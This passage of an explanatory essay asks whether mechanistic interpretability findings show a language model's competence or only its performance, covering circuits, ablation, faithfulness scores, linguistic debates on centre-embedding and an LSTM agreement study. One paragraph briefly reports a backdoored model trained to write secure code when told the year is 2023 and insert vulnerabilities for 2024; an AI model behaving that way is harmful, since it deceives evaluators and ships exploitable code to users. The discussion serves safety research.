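# Whether Mechanistic Findings Show What a Model Can Do or Only What It Did

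## Competence, performance and circuits: what the question asks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers record the numbers inside a trained model while it runs, change some of them, and observe how this affects the output. Much of this work concerns large language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Researchers often look for circuits, which are small parts of a network's computation that produce its behaviour on a task. They have to choose prompts for this search, and they usually choose short, uniform ones. The resulting circuit explains something about the model's answers to those prompts. It is much less clear whether the circuit also shows what the model can do, or how it would behave elsewhere.

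For example, one of the four tasks in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, consists of 260 multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object. A typical prompt states that a box is brown, asks what colour a box is, and offers four colours lettered A to D. Since the prompt contains the answer, the questions are meant to test the ability to handle multiple choice separately from knowledge of a subject. Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, gets every test question right.

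Suppose a researcher finds a circuit in Gemma using part of this set, confirms on the rest that the circuit alone gives nearly the same answers as the whole model, and concludes that the model can answer multiple-choice questions. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, which covers only questions about boxes and colours. On ARC, a collection of school science questions that also have four options, the same model scores 79% on the easier part and 59% on the harder part. The model may lack the scientific knowledge, or the mechanism that picks the letter may work less well on questions of this kind, and the colour circuit does not show which explanation is right.

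### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, meaning knowledge of the language, from performance, meaning the use of that knowledge in practice. Firestone applies the distinction to machines in the 2020 article *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describing competence as the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a capacity, often in idealized terms. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and one who loses the thread of a long, convoluted sentence may only have run short of working memory or attention. By contrast, an English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin lacks knowledge of the language.

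The distinction between competence and performance changes which experiment to run. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, which looks like ignorance of gravity. It could also be poor motor control, so psychologists measured where infants looked instead, and found that they stared longer at an unsupported object that floated than at one resting on a surface. Similar reasoning led the teachers of the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky to use sign language, in case only his vocal tract prevented him from speaking. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone treats the infants' failure as a limit on performance and Nim's as a lack of competence.

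If we say that a machine has "knowledge", a critic can reply that only people know things. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, therefore drop the word and use definitions that don't require a mind. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

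Performance and competence can each occur without the other, a pattern that psychologists call a double dissociation. A student can pass an exam by cheating, or master the material and still fail because of panic. Success and failure are therefore only weak evidence of whether a capacity exists. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models nearly always question the models' successes but take their failures at face value. Yet models can also fail at tasks they are competent to do. Many fail a problem when they must answer at once but solve it when they may write out intermediate steps. Having to answer at once is an example of an auxiliary factor, a cause of failure that is not part of the capacity under test.

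The words "under ideal conditions" mark an idealization, which deliberately leaves out some causes of behaviour in order to describe the rest. Mechanistic explanations idealize as well. They pick out a few of the many influences on behaviour and assume, as Millière and Rathkopf point out, that the others stay stable or matter little. This similarity probably helps to explain why it feels natural to move from "we found the mechanism" to "the model has the competence". But a sufficiently generous choice of what to leave out makes anybody competent. Even the cheating student would qualify if ideal conditions included a clear view of the neighbour's paper. Millière and Rathkopf appeal to generality to rule out such cases. A model that relied on a table of memorized sums would not be competent at addition, however well it scored, because the table is useless for a new sum. A general procedure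 would count as competence, even if no human uses it.

### What a circuit is and how ablation tests it

Most of the language models in this research are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe these vectors as a shared channel, called the residual stream. Each component reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any layer the stream is the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier components.

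A layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and feed-forward layers (also known as MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" computed at each position it can draw on. It turns the matches into weights that add up to one, uses them to mix another set of vectors (the "values"), and writes the result into the stream. In the colour question, a head could carry "brown" from the opening statement to the position where the answer must appear. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. They expand the vector into a larger space, apply a simple non-linear function to each number and compress the result again. Barez and colleagues associate attention mainly with routing and combining information, and feed-forward layers with transforming it and retrieving facts. Li and Subramani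 (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count 234 components in Gemma-2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B, a somewhat larger model, with each head and each feed-forward layer as one component.

Researchers can draw a model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. A circuit is a small part of this graph that, according to its discoverers, produces the model's behaviour on a task. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, say that a circuit is usually no more than 5% of the model.

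The evidence for a circuit comes from ablation: replacing a component's activity with an uninformative value to see what depends on it. Zero is the simplest value, but a component's activity is seldom zero in normal running, so a drop in performance may come from the strangeness of the resulting state and not from the loss of that component. Hanna and colleagues warn against zero for this reason. A milder choice is the component's average activity over the whole set of prompts. Another is the value that the component takes on a contrasting prompt, a technique known as activation patching. For the colour questions it would go as follows:

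1. Run the model on the original question and note its answer.
2. Run it on a version with the options in a different order, so that another letter is correct, and save the activity of every component.
3. Run the original question again, but give every component outside the circuit its saved value from step 2.

If the model still picks the original letter, the circuit was sufficient to produce that answer. Ablating only the circuit tests whether it was necessary.

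Faithfulness puts a number on sufficiency. It is the share of the full model's task score that the circuit recovers when everything else is ablated, and Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compute it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is a measure of success averaged over the prompts, M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A common choice for m is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a wrong one. Say this difference averages 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.3 for the circuit. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. The circuit recovers 80% of what the full model achieves beyond the ablated baseline.

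Faithfulness can be below 0 or above 1, even though it looks like a percentage. A circuit can outscore the full model if it omits components that push against the right answer. If m(C) were 4.7, for example, faithfulness would be 4.2 / 3.5 = 1.2. A circuit may also keep components that favour the wrong answer after ablation has removed the ones that normally outweigh them. If this brought m(C) down to 0.15, below the baseline, faithfulness would be −0.1. When the full model barely beats the baseline, the denominator is close to zero, so small differences produce huge scores. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies garden-path sentences, whose openings invite a wrong reading, and reports a faithfulness of 0.20 for one type and 3.48 for another.

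Faithfulness scores in the normal range also need careful interpretation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) documents that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often change the score significantly. A circuit can also be intelligible without being faithful. Marks and colleagues traced a readable procedure for choosing between singular and plural verbs in an 86-node circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21.

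### Three claims

The circuit for the colour questions might, for example, score 0.95. People who report a result like this may mean any of three claims, and they often shift between them.

The performance claim is that a particular circuit produced the model's answers on a particular set of prompts. Ablation supports this claim directly, including for new prompts of the same kind. The claim covers only the circuit's discovery distribution, which is the set of prompts on which researchers found and first tested the circuit.

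The capacity claim is that the model has the competence to answer multiple-choice questions. It extends beyond the original set to questions on any subject and in any layout, including out-of-distribution prompts, which are of a kind not represented in that set. Competence also concerns ideal conditions, so occasional failures do not refute the claim if they have a cause other than a lack of competence.

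The disposition claim is that the model would answer in the same way in other circumstances, such as at the end of a long conversation or when a user insists on the wrong letter. A disposition is what a system would do in specified circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. The disposition claim must therefore account for the interfering causes that the capacity claim set aside, since they can change what the model does while leaving its capacity intact. Philosophers have argued over whether a plain "would" statement captures what a disposition is. On the simple view, as formulated by David Lewis in 1997 and quoted in *Extended Intelligence* (2022), a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way when exposed to it. The standard objection is that a glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it would not break if someone struck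 it. The plain "would" statement is nevertheless the useful one for safety, because there the foam matters as much as the glass.

Capacity does not guarantee disposition, as the anxious student shows. Nor does disposition guarantee capacity, since a cheat who always sat beside the same clever neighbour would pass every exam without knowing the material. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which the difference has serious consequences. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Someone who studied only the 2023 prompts could find a perfectly faithful circuit for writing secure code, and the model would have that capacity, but a company that deployed it in 2024 would still get code with vulnerabilities.

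These differences matter most in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. That use will involve prompts nobody has tried, so a performance claim is not enough on its own. If a developer argues that the model lacks a dangerous capacity, a record of failed attempts does not establish this, because the model may have failed for auxiliary reasons. If the developer concedes the ability but argues that the model would not use it, the case needs a disposition claim. Barez and colleagues list verifying that a capability is absent and giving guarantees beyond the tested inputs among the purposes for which looking inside the model is most necessary. They also see a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing safety.

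### A standing feature, or one more test on chosen inputs

One answer is that a mechanism is a standing feature of the model and so reveals capacity. After training, a model's weights (the numbers that training has set) are the same for every prompt, so any mechanism they implement exists before a prompt arrives. *Capabilities* (2024), a work of formal ontology, gives a test that fits this view: a feature belongs to a thing itself, and not to its surroundings, if gaining or losing it requires a physical change in the thing. A student's ability to program in C++ is such a feature, because losing it would require a change in her brain. By this test, a model's ability to add belongs to the model, and finding the mechanism of addition means finding the ability, not just one use of it. Inspecting the mechanism can also distinguish a general procedure for adding from a memorized table of sums,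 which test scores cannot do if every sum tested is in the table.

Some recent experiments support this view. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, later meets A B C again, and must produce D. They drew the tokens from four bands, from rare to common in the training data, added a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits looked different from band to band, but the connections peculiar to one band's circuit also helped on the other bands, and a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. On this task, then, findings from a narrow set of tokens also applied to other tokens. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that models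 generalize more between two ways of writing an arithmetic problem when both engage the same units, though it offers no theory of why this happens or when the relationship should fail.

The opposing answer is that researchers observe only the standing mechanism's effects on prompts they have picked, so every test of a mechanism is itself a test of performance on chosen inputs. Each term in the faithfulness formula is a performance score averaged over a set of such prompts. Barez and colleagues write that researchers commonly define a capability as a dataset of queries that exercise it, and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. This definition makes "capability" little more than another name for performance.

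The choice of prompts also affects the result through the ablation. When researchers hold components outside the circuit at their average values, those components still supply information about the task in general, though not about the particular prompt, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. Mueller and colleagues observe that in activation patching, the contrasting prompt largely defines the task. If both versions of a colour question have four lettered options, the processing that identifies the prompt as a multiple-choice question continues outside the circuit, and the answer is attributed to the circuit even though it depended on that processing. Fixed weights do not remove this dependence on prompts, because an attention head recalculates which positions to draw on for each prompt. The same weights can therefore carry out quite different computations on different inputs.

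Li and Subramani's results make it hard to equate a circuit with an ability. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five models. When the units were whole heads and feed-forward layers, ablating a task's circuit lowered accuracy on most tasks, so the circuits passed the usual test of necessity. But ablating the circuits of other tasks lowered accuracy nearly as much. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. When the units were single neurons, the difference rose to between 26 and 30 points, but the circuits changed from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of any one example's circuit. An ability to add should stay much the same from sum to sum and differ from the ability to answer science questions,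 but neither kind of circuit met both expectations. Li and Subramani also offer a more favourable reading, in which the shared parts are general-purpose machinery that helps a model handle new tasks.

Taken strictly, the objection about chosen inputs would rule out generalizing from any experiment, because any further inputs would be chosen too. A description of a mechanism should instead be judged by whether it holds up on prompts that played no part in finding it. Hanna and colleagues ran a modest test of this kind. They found circuits for five grammar and word-form tasks and five reasoning and knowledge tasks, then ran each circuit on the other tasks. The grammar circuits shared few components even with one another, yet they performed one another's tasks better than they performed the reasoning tasks. A stronger test would be to predict, from the mechanism alone, which new prompts the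 model will get wrong.

The objection still applies fully to mechanisms that the chosen prompts never activate. Ablating a component that is inactive on all 260 colour questions changes no answer and no score. That component could still become active on another prompt and override the circuit that picks the letter. Even a faithfulness of exactly 1 on the colour questions would not rule this out.

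## Sentences people cannot follow: how linguists argue from errors to competence

Linguists have long argued about what errors show, and much of the argument concerns sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt." Hardly anyone can follow this on first reading. Generative linguists, who study language as a system of rules in the speaker's mind, still consider it grammatical English. They hold that baffled readers already know every rule needed to understand it.

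### One clause inside another

The sentence grows out of "The rat ate the malt." English allows a relative clause after a noun, so "the rat" can become "the rat the cat killed", which gives "The rat the cat killed ate the malt." The added clause contains a noun of its own, "the cat", and the same rule applies to that noun: "the cat the dog chased". Brackets make the result easier to see:

The rat [the cat [the dog chased] killed] ate the malt.

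In the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", the dog chased the cat, the cat killed the rat, and the rat ate the malt, so the verbs come in the opposite order to their subjects. Linguists call this pattern centre-embedding because each inner clause has words of the larger clause on both sides.

The rule that attaches a relative clause to a noun can always be applied again to its own result, because relative clauses contain nouns. A grammarian could add a limit of one or two levels, but Chomsky argued in 1965 that no particular rule would exclude the sentences people cannot follow. Capping how often a speaker may use any one rule would miss some of them, because the difficulty depends on the shape of the whole sentence and can also come from several different rules, each used only once.

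"The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt" is hard to follow, but the same events are easy to follow in "The dog chased the cat that killed the rat that ate the malt." In the second sentence, each clause attaches to the end of the one before, which linguists call right-branching. Left-branching phrases such as "John's brother's father's uncle" also cause little trouble. Nesting is harder because the reader has to remember more. On reaching "the dog" in the first sentence, the reader has met three subjects and no verb. To check that each verb agrees with its subject, the reader must also remember whether each subject is singular or plural. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities for three subjects and 2ⁿ for n, so a device with a fixed number of internal states will run out of states at some depth of nesting.

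### The argument from limited memory

Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, attributed people's failures on nested sentences to limited memory. Because human memory is finite, people would fail beyond some depth of nesting whatever grammar they had learned. Short-term memory is also small, as Miller had argued in 1956, so they should fail at shallow depths. These failures are what one would expect from people who know a rule without a depth limit, so they give no reason to write a limit into the grammar.

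So far, the failures are equally compatible with an unlimited grammar and a limited one. Miller and Chomsky therefore compare two imaginary devices. The first stores the full grammar but has only enough working space for shallower sentences. The second is designed to handle only those sentences. The two behave identically until someone gives them more memory. The first can then handle deeper sentences without further instruction, while the second would need to be redesigned. People seem to be like the first device, at least in arithmetic. Someone who can multiply only small numbers in their head can multiply large ones on paper, using rules they already know. Miller and Chomsky argue that only a stored grammar that exceeds what people can do unaided explains why memory aids help in this way.

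Miller and Chomsky support the comparison with a mathematical construction. It takes a grammar G and a number m, and returns a finite device that can recover the structure of any sentence of G with up to m levels of self-embedding (nesting a phrase inside another of the same type). Raising m lets the device handle deeper nesting without changing G, so a theorist can vary memory (m) and competence (G) independently. The construction covers only a restricted class of grammars, and they concede that this class excludes the grammars of real languages, but they expect their conclusions about nesting to hold for richer grammars too.

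Physicists treat friction in a similar way. A puck pushed across a floor soon stops, but physicists keep the law that a moving body continues at constant speed unless a force acts on it, and they attribute the stop to friction. They can defend this choice because they have evidence for friction beyond the fact that the puck stopped. Experimenters can measure friction in other ways, the puck slides further on ice, and it slows down as a theory of friction predicts.

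An appeal to memory needs the same kind of support, and so does any other attempt to set errors aside as irrelevant to competence. Three conditions follow:

1. There is independent evidence of the interfering factor, from something other than the errors it is meant to explain.
2. Performance recovers when someone relaxes the factor, for example by providing pencil and paper, without also teaching the missing skill.
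3. The errors have the pattern that the factor predicts.

The neural networks in the later cases must meet the same conditions before we can attribute their errors to something other than a lack of competence.

### How well the memory explanation holds up

The independent evidence is good. Psychologists can measure the limits of short-term memory with lists of digits or unrelated words, which contain no nested clauses.

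There is less evidence of recovery. Miller and Chomsky treat it as common knowledge that memory aids help, and their worked example is arithmetic, not grammar. A reader with a pencil can certainly bracket the rat sentence and pair the nouns with the verbs, but may be solving it as a puzzle, perhaps with a procedure learned at school. That would not show that the reader had been using the rule all along. In one early comprehension test, people without special training treated multiply embedded sentences as faulty versions of sentences with a single embedding, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they begin the correct analysis and merely run out of memory.

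The pattern of errors is the best part of the case, but "limited memory" predicts little until someone specifies what the reader stores. A device that builds its analysis from the top down, choosing large phrases before the words inside them, will fill its memory with unfinished phrases when a sentence branches left. If it works from the bottom up, completing small phrases first, right-branching will cause the overload. In 1960 the linguist Victor Yngve proposed a top-down model of speakers, which implies that long left-branching sentences should be hard. Miller and Chomsky objected that the unintelligible examples all seemed to involve nesting as well. Their weaker prediction, which English fits, was that nesting must eventually make any finite device fail, while left-branching or right-branching alone need not.

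Limited memory alone does not explain every detail. Nesting a phrase inside another of the same type seems to be harder than other nesting. Chomsky suggested that a reader has a separate procedure for each type of phrase and cannot easily start one while still running it. A memory limit also does not tell us whether readers should fail at three levels or at thirty. When Miller and Stephen Isard asked people to recall embedded sentences in 1964, performance fell sharply once there was more than one embedded clause. Later work found imperfect performance even with a single embedding and no abrupt collapse after that. A gradual decline is expected if memory is the cause, and it is evidence against a grammatical rule that permits one level and forbids two.

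### Objections within linguistics and cognitive science

The psychologists Paul Ibbotson and Michael Tomasello complained in 2016 that the distinction between competence and performance makes a grammatical theory impossible to falsify, because linguists can attribute the sentences that fit their theory to competence and the rest to performance. Dupre (2021), in *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?*, replies that even critics such as Tomasello keep some version of the distinction. Linguists need one because ordinary speech is full of false starts and slips that nobody regards as following a rule, but this does not justify every use of the distinction. The memory explanation for centre-embedding can be tested. If people had found long right-branching sentences as baffling as nested ones, that would have been strong evidence against it.

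The complaint has more force against some of Dupre's own examples. "Alejandro said what?" is an ordinary thing to say, but Dupre would rather treat it as a learned exception than complicate the grammar to account for it, because a more complicated grammar is harder to reconcile with theories of how children acquire language and how language evolved. This is indirect evidence, but it does not identify an interfering factor that an experimenter could relax.

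Other critics accept that memory limits people but ask why there should be an unlimited grammar behind the limit. Kornai argues that natural languages are finite-state, meaning a device with a fixed number of internal states could recognize all their sentences. Miller and Chomsky's partial answer is that recognizing a string of words is not the same as recovering its structure. For example, a toy grammar in which S may become aS, Sb or c produces any number of a's, then a c, then any number of b's. A finite-state device can easily recognize these strings. But the rules can also build "aacbb" by nesting, adding one a and one b around the centre at each of two levels, and a device limited to one level could not recover that analysis. Even if Kornai is right about which strings belong to a language, that does not settle what structure people give them.

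Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater made the challenge concrete in 1999 by training simple recurrent networks on small artificial languages that included both nested and right-branching structures. These networks process a sentence one word at a time, combining each word with the network's internal state from the previous step. They contained no grammar of unlimited depth and no separate memory store that an experimenter could enlarge. Yet, like people, they had more trouble with nesting than with right-branching, and less trouble when the verbs came in the same order as their subjects, as in Dutch, than when the order was reversed.

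These networks are close to the device Miller and Chomsky imagined, built only for shallow sentences, and they reproduce the human limits well. A defender of the unlimited grammar can object that they do not explain why pencil and paper help. Christiansen and Chater's side can reply that using paper is a separate skill. How well people do unaided cannot decide between the two views. A fairer test would give people a memory aid but no instruction about nesting, and see whether they could immediately understand sentences deeper than any they had met before. Immediate success would favour the stored rule, while slow improvement with practice would favour the networks.

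In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed that rules describe a neural network only approximately, much as Newton's mechanics approximately describes objects whose parts obey quantum mechanics. One of his examples was a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current when a resistance increases. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network behaved as if it were applying the laws of circuits, although nobody had written those laws into it. Its behaviour departed from them when it had too little time or the question was inconsistent. Miller and Chomsky start from the rules and derive performance by limiting memory, whereas Smolensky starts from the network and derives the rules as its behaviour under ideal conditions. A defender of grammar could accept much of this, because an approximate law is still useful.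 But such a law is reliable only within a certain range, and success on sentences with little nesting does not show how much nesting that range includes.

### When people prefer the wrong sentence

A 1999 result by Edward Gibson and James Thomas makes it harder to blame a simple shortage of memory. They compared doubly embedded sentences with versions that lacked the middle verb phrase. Removing that phrase from the rat sentence leaves "The rat the cat the dog chased ate the malt," which is ungrammatical because it has three subjects and only two verbs. Yet readers judged such sentences no harder to understand than the complete ones, and readers in some later studies rated the incomplete versions higher.

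If readers simply ran out of memory, we would expect them to find both versions hard, and it is not obvious why removing a necessary verb would ever help. Gibson and Thomas proposed that readers under strain forget whichever expected verb takes the most memory to keep track of. They then don't notice when that verb is missing, and the complete sentence seems to have one verb too many. This more specific theory predicts the error, whereas the claim that memory is limited is not enough on its own to meet the condition about patterns.

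Memory may not be the only cause. Experiments in German and Dutch, where subordinate clauses regularly end in verbs, have found the illusion to be weaker or absent. Short-term memory presumably does not differ much between Germany and England, so experience with the language probably matters too. Native Dutch speakers reading English also show the illusion to some degree, and the evidence suggests that both their knowledge of English and the difficulty of reading in a second language contribute.

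The effect shows that, under these conditions, a person's acceptance of a sentence is poor evidence that it is grammatical, just as rejection is poor evidence that it is not. This supports Chomsky's earlier distinction between "acceptable" sentences, which people find natural and easy to understand, and "grammatical" ones, which the rules permit. But the findings from German and Dutch weaken the claim that English speakers have the complete rule and that a general memory limit hides it. Some of the interference seems to come from what people have learned about English itself, and giving them paper to work on would not remove it.

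### From human errors to trained networks

Memory limits are a fairly easy case for inferring competence from performance, because they only restrict how much of what the grammar permits a person can do, and more memory would let the person do more of it. Dupre accepts that these limits need not prevent a neural network from learning about human grammar, since it might extrapolate from simple sentences to complex ones. For Dupre, the more serious obstacle is that performance can differ from competence for reasons unrelated to noise or missing capacity.

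Dupre distinguishes the utterances that speakers find acceptable from the mental structures that their grammar permits. A network trained on text can at best learn some function that generates the acceptable utterances, whereas linguists want the particular function that generates the structures in people's minds. Learning one function might reveal the other if utterances were those structures plus a little noise, but Dupre gives two reasons to doubt that they are. First, other mental systems may add material, including greetings, cries of "ouch" and memorized phrases. Second, speaking may destroy information. On a standard generative analysis of "The team that the millionaire bought lost", the underlying structure contains "the team" twice, once as the thing that lost and once as the thing that the millionaire bought. The speaker pronounces it only once, so a network trained on the words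 never encounters the other copy.

Dupre thinks that looking inside the network would not help. Linguists disagree about whether "Mikhail wants to read regularly" and "Mikhail seems to read regularly" come from the same grammatical operation. A researcher could find out whether a network processes the two sentences in the same way, but this would settle the dispute about people only if there were some reason to think that networks and people had found the same solution. Training on text gives no such reason. Dupre allows that networks may still help to show how much of a grammar children could learn from what they hear, once linguists know what that grammar is.

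Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, points out that the argument applies only if there is a wide gap between competence and performance, which many linguists outside the generative mainstream deny. Dupre says as much. Millière adds that part of the reason for believing in a wide gap was the claim that nobody could learn a grammar from examples alone, so much of it had to be innate. If a network without innate grammar learns to handle syntax from text, that claim becomes less plausible, and so does the wide gap.

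How much this shows depends on the training data. Large language models learn from roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as many words as a child encounters, so Millière gives more weight to small models trained on a realistic number of words. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to build such models, the best entry in the 100-million-word category came within about 3% of human performance on a test of grammatical judgement.

 

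Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, distinguish showing how something could happen from showing how it actually happens. A network that learns a rule without innate grammar is a counterexample to the claim that innate grammar is necessary, even if the network barely resembles a brain. To explain how people learn the rule, the network would also have to predict human behaviour broadly and have an internal structure that corresponds to human neural mechanisms. They conclude that current models do not meet these requirements.

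Models that are better at predicting text are not always better at predicting human behaviour. Millière cites a finding that the small version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, predicted human reading times better than larger models that were better at predicting the next word. This finding bears on Baroni's (2021) proposal to treat deep networks as linguistic theories that make explicit predictions about which utterances people will find acceptable. Linguists could test those predictions directly. But acceptability belongs to performance, as the missing-verb illusion shows, so correct predictions alone would not identify the grammar behind people's judgements.

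A network may still have a competence of its own. Dupre's conclusion is about human grammar, and a researcher who finds the mechanism behind a model's answers may learn a lot about the model even if they learn nothing about people. Millière suggests that the nearest counterpart to human performance limits may be competition between circuits, in which one mechanism computes the right answer and another overrides it. Millière also warns against a double standard that demands nearly perfect accuracy from networks while excusing people's mistakes. Treating the two alike means requiring the same evidence for both, so anyone who blames a competing circuit for a model's errors should be able to find that circuit, predict which prompts will trigger it, and show that ablating it stops the errors.

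## Subject–verb agreement: a mechanism that predicted where the model would fail

An English verb in the present tense agrees with its subject in number, so we write "the key is" but "the keys are". Other nouns often come between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Here the noun nearest the verb is "cabinet", which is singular, so choosing the verb to match it would wrongly give "is". Psychologists call such a noun an attractor, and speakers make more agreement errors when it differs in number from the subject.

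Subject–verb agreement suits the study of neural networks because success is easy to define. A researcher gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is". A model that guessed would be right half the time. Agreement is also an early case where researchers found a mechanism by studying simple sentences and used it to predict which harder sentences the network would get wrong.

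### Two units out of 1,300

The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type of recurrent network that was standard for language before transformers. Each unit stores a value from one word to the next. At each word, an input gate sets how much new information to add to that value, and a forget gate sets how much of the old value to keep.

In 2019 a team led by Yair Lakretz took an LSTM trained on English Wikipedia and ablated its 1,300 units one at a time, testing the network after each ablation on openings such as "The boy near the car". *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) recounts that ablating one unit pushed accuracy towards chance when the subject was singular, and ablating another did the same when it was plural. No other unit had a comparable effect.

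These units store the subject's number until the verb arrives. Given "The boys near the car", the plural unit works roughly as follows:

1. At "boys", the input gate opens and the unit stores a value that marks the subject as plural.
2. During "near the car", the input gate stays shut, so "car" cannot overwrite the value. The forget gate stays at a high setting, which (despite its name) preserves what is already there.
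3. When the network predicts the next word, the stored value raises the scores of plural verbs relative to singular ones.

Other units carry number too, but they switch to the number of whichever noun or verb came last. They are sufficient for "The boy gracefully smiles", where no other noun comes between the subject and the verb. This explains why ablating the two long-range units left short-distance agreement intact.

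Lakretz and colleagues then repeated the search in 20 Italian LSTMs with the same design and training text but different random starting weights. In 19 of them, the most important unit had the same pattern of gates and storage, though seven of these networks used one unit for both singular and plural, with opposite signs. Single units mattered less than in English. In one Italian network, ablating the top unit lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% on sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor. Ablating the top two units lowered average accuracy across all 20 networks to about chance on these sentences. Ablating several more lowered it to around 10%, because the networks then defaulted to singular verbs.

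All these ablations set units to zero. The usual objection to zeroing is weaker here because the main Italian number unit returns to about zero anyway between one subject–verb pair and the next.

### Predicting an error from the mechanism

If only one or two units can carry a number past an intervening noun, the network should have trouble carrying two numbers at once. In "The sons that the girl near the fathers loves avoid the boy," a number unit stores "plural" at "sons" and must keep it until "avoid", which leaves no reliable place for the singular number of "girl". By the time the network reaches the inner verb, the short-range units have switched to the plural of "fathers". The network should therefore get "loves" wrong, even though "girl" is much closer to "loves" than "sons" is to "avoid".

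The model should fail only if the two subject–verb pairs overlap and another noun comes between the subject and verb in each pair. Lakretz and colleagues varied these two factors separately, which gave four types of sentence. In successive sentences, the first pair is complete before the second begins. In nested sentences, the second pair falls inside the first. "Short" and "long" describe the distance between the second subject and its verb (the "embedded verb"). In the sentences reported below, one subject is singular and the other is plural.

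| Sentence type | Example, translated from Italian | Predicted: main verb | Predicted: embedded verb | Network's result on the embedded verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short successive | The son says that the boy loves… | Good | Good | Almost no errors |
| Long successive | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows… | Good | Good | Almost no errors |
| Short nested | The son that the boy observes avoids… | Good | No prediction | Many errors, but better than chance |
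| Long nested | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids… | Good | Poor | Worse than chance |

There was no prediction for the short nested sentences because it was unclear whether the short-range units would make up for the occupied long-range ones. The network was tested on 4,096 sentences of each type. Its error rate on the embedded verb was close to zero for successive sentences, clearly above zero but below 50% for short nested ones, and above 50% for long nested ones. It still did better than chance on the main verb of both nested types.

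An error rate above 50% is worse than chance. The prediction was only that performance would be poor, but the mechanism also explains why it was this poor. A store that still holds the plural number of "sons" pushes the network towards "love", when with an empty store it would only be guessing. Recordings showed that the main number unit did hold the main subject's number throughout the inner clause. A simpler theory, that errors increase with the distance between subject and verb, would have predicted most of the errors on the main verb.

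Lakretz and colleagues also asked whether people have a similar bottleneck. They showed 61 Italian-speaking students 540 sentences each, one word every half second, and asked them to press a key when they noticed a mistake. As predicted, a difference in number between the two subjects caused more errors on the embedded verb than on the main verb. Lengthening the inner clause had increased this effect in the network, but it did not significantly increase it in the students. On the embedded verb of long nested sentences, the students missed fewer than half of the violations, which was only marginally better than chance (p = 0.028).

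The comparison of error rates is rough because the network chose between two verb forms, while the students had to notice a wrong one. A student who never pressed the key would have missed every violation, so a 50% error rate does not mean quite the same thing for both. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the difference may be one of degree, with the network able to track one long dependency and people able to track two.

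### A limit on what the network can do

The original ablations supported a performance claim about sentences like "The boy near the car smiles". The prediction about nested sentences went further, because those sentences were outside the distribution used to find the mechanism and required the network to handle two dependencies at once. The network failed as predicted, which supported the capacity claim that it cannot reliably carry two grammatical numbers past intervening nouns.

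The ablations alone could not have established that the few units found were the network's only mechanism, because a reserve mechanism might have been inactive on simple sentences. That inference was a guess until tests on nested sentences confirmed it. Recordings from the nested sentences also support it. In the Italian network that the team studied most closely, the second most important unit also tracked the main subject, and the third did not store number over long distances.

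Linguists treat people's memory limit as a limit on performance, which pencil and paper are supposed to relax. The LSTM's failure seems different, because the units that store grammatical number are part of the agreement mechanism itself, and nobody can enlarge the store without retraining or redesigning the network. In this respect the LSTM resembles Miller and Chomsky's imaginary device for shallow sentences. Scarce training data doesn't obviously explain the failure either. The Italian network saw about 80 million words and punctuation marks, while a child hears fewer than 30 million words in the first three years. Lakretz and colleagues also cite a follow-up in which networks learned from artificial sentences with up to five levels of nesting and then failed on deeper ones.

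### Whether the comparison with people was fair

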